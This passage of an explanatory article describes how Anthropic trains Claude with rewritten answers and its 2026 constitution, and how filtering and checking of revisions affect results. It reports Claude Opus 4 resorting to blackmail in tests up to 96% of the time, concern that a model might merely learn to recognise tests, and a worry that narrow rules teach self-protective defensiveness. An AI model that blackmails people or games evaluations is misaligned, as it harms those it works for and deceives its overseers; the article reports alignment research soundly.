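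The researchers suspect that this kind of training needs more carefully chosen prompts and more safeguards against changing the model too much. The failure shows that a model may not improve by imitating revisions, even when every revision has been checked. Fine-tuning on checked text could still work, because language models learn differently from image generators.

Checking for correctness can also miss a fault that all the revisions share. Some pictures from the trained generators had muted colours and plain, pale backgrounds. Wu and colleagues think this came from the wording of the feedback instructions, which specified natural light and moderate contrast and included an example with a plain background. A check for the right objects would have accepted a picture of two sinks even if the background was plain.

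### How Anthropic used rewritten answers in 2026

Earlier results from *Teaching Claude Why* showed that rewriting answers to ethical dilemmas greatly reduced misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. That experiment involved more than removing harmful content. In one training example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains what the architect should find out first and suggests different levels of approval for different risks. A weaker answer might show poor judgement without containing anything dangerous, which is harder to spot than advice on shoplifting.

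A fresh copy of Claude did the final rewriting. Kutasov and colleagues describe no filter after this step, but they did filter their other training data:

| Training data | How Claude produced it | Filter described |
|---|---|---|
| Situations much like the tests | Claude responded to temptations to misbehave | An AI judge removed responses that gave in |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | Claude drafted answers, then rewrote them | None after the rewrite |
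| Documents about the constitution | Claude drafted documents, then rewrote them | Claude scored them, and the researchers kept the better ones |

Kutasov and colleagues compared training with and without the rewriting step, but not rewritten answers with and without a check, so they did not test the effect of leaving revisions unverified. Their results show that the rewrites were useful as they were. A filter might have made them more useful, or it might only have removed good examples.

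Their filtering experiments show that a poor judge can make a check much less useful. The AI judge's filter on the test-like situations helped only a little. Filtering with scores from the preference model used in Claude's ordinary training gave an even worse result. They believe this preference model was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such situations.

About 3 million tokens of the advice data reduced misbehaviour as much as roughly 85 million tokens of improved responses to test-like situations. In the advice data, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests Claude itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which makes it less likely that Claude had merely learned to recognise the tests.

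To test whether such gains would last, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but all three improved versions had trained on documents about the constitution, and only some had also trained on specially written conversations. So the experiment doesn't show whether rewritten answers would have had a lasting effect without the documents.

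According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never used blackmail in the original tests, whereas Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. They credit several changes to training, so the rewritten answers account for only part of the improvement. A perfect score also shows only how the models behave in the situations tested. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran further simulations looking for similar misbehaviour in models from six developers, including its own.

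### What the constitution does in training now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data. The data include material that teaches Claude the constitution's contents, conversations where it might apply, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

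The last two closely resemble the revisions and the AI labels in the 2022 method. Training on documents about the constitution is new, because SL-CAI's training text left out the principles. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on a large set of such documents, including stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic moved away from a list of rules partly because it thinks that teaching a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Claude's Constitution* of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might also learn to put protecting itself ahead of that person's needs. They present this as their current understanding and don't cite an experiment in that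 passage.

If they are right, the averaging argument understates the damage from faults that many revisions share. Recommending therapy in every revision might make the model more defensive in unrelated conversations, as well as making it recommend therapy too often. A check for harmful content alone wouldn't catch this habit in the revisions.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* page still described the document as playing "a crucial role in our training process". When Anthropic announced the constitution, it didn't say how much of Claude's training data comes from rewritten answers or how it checks those answers.
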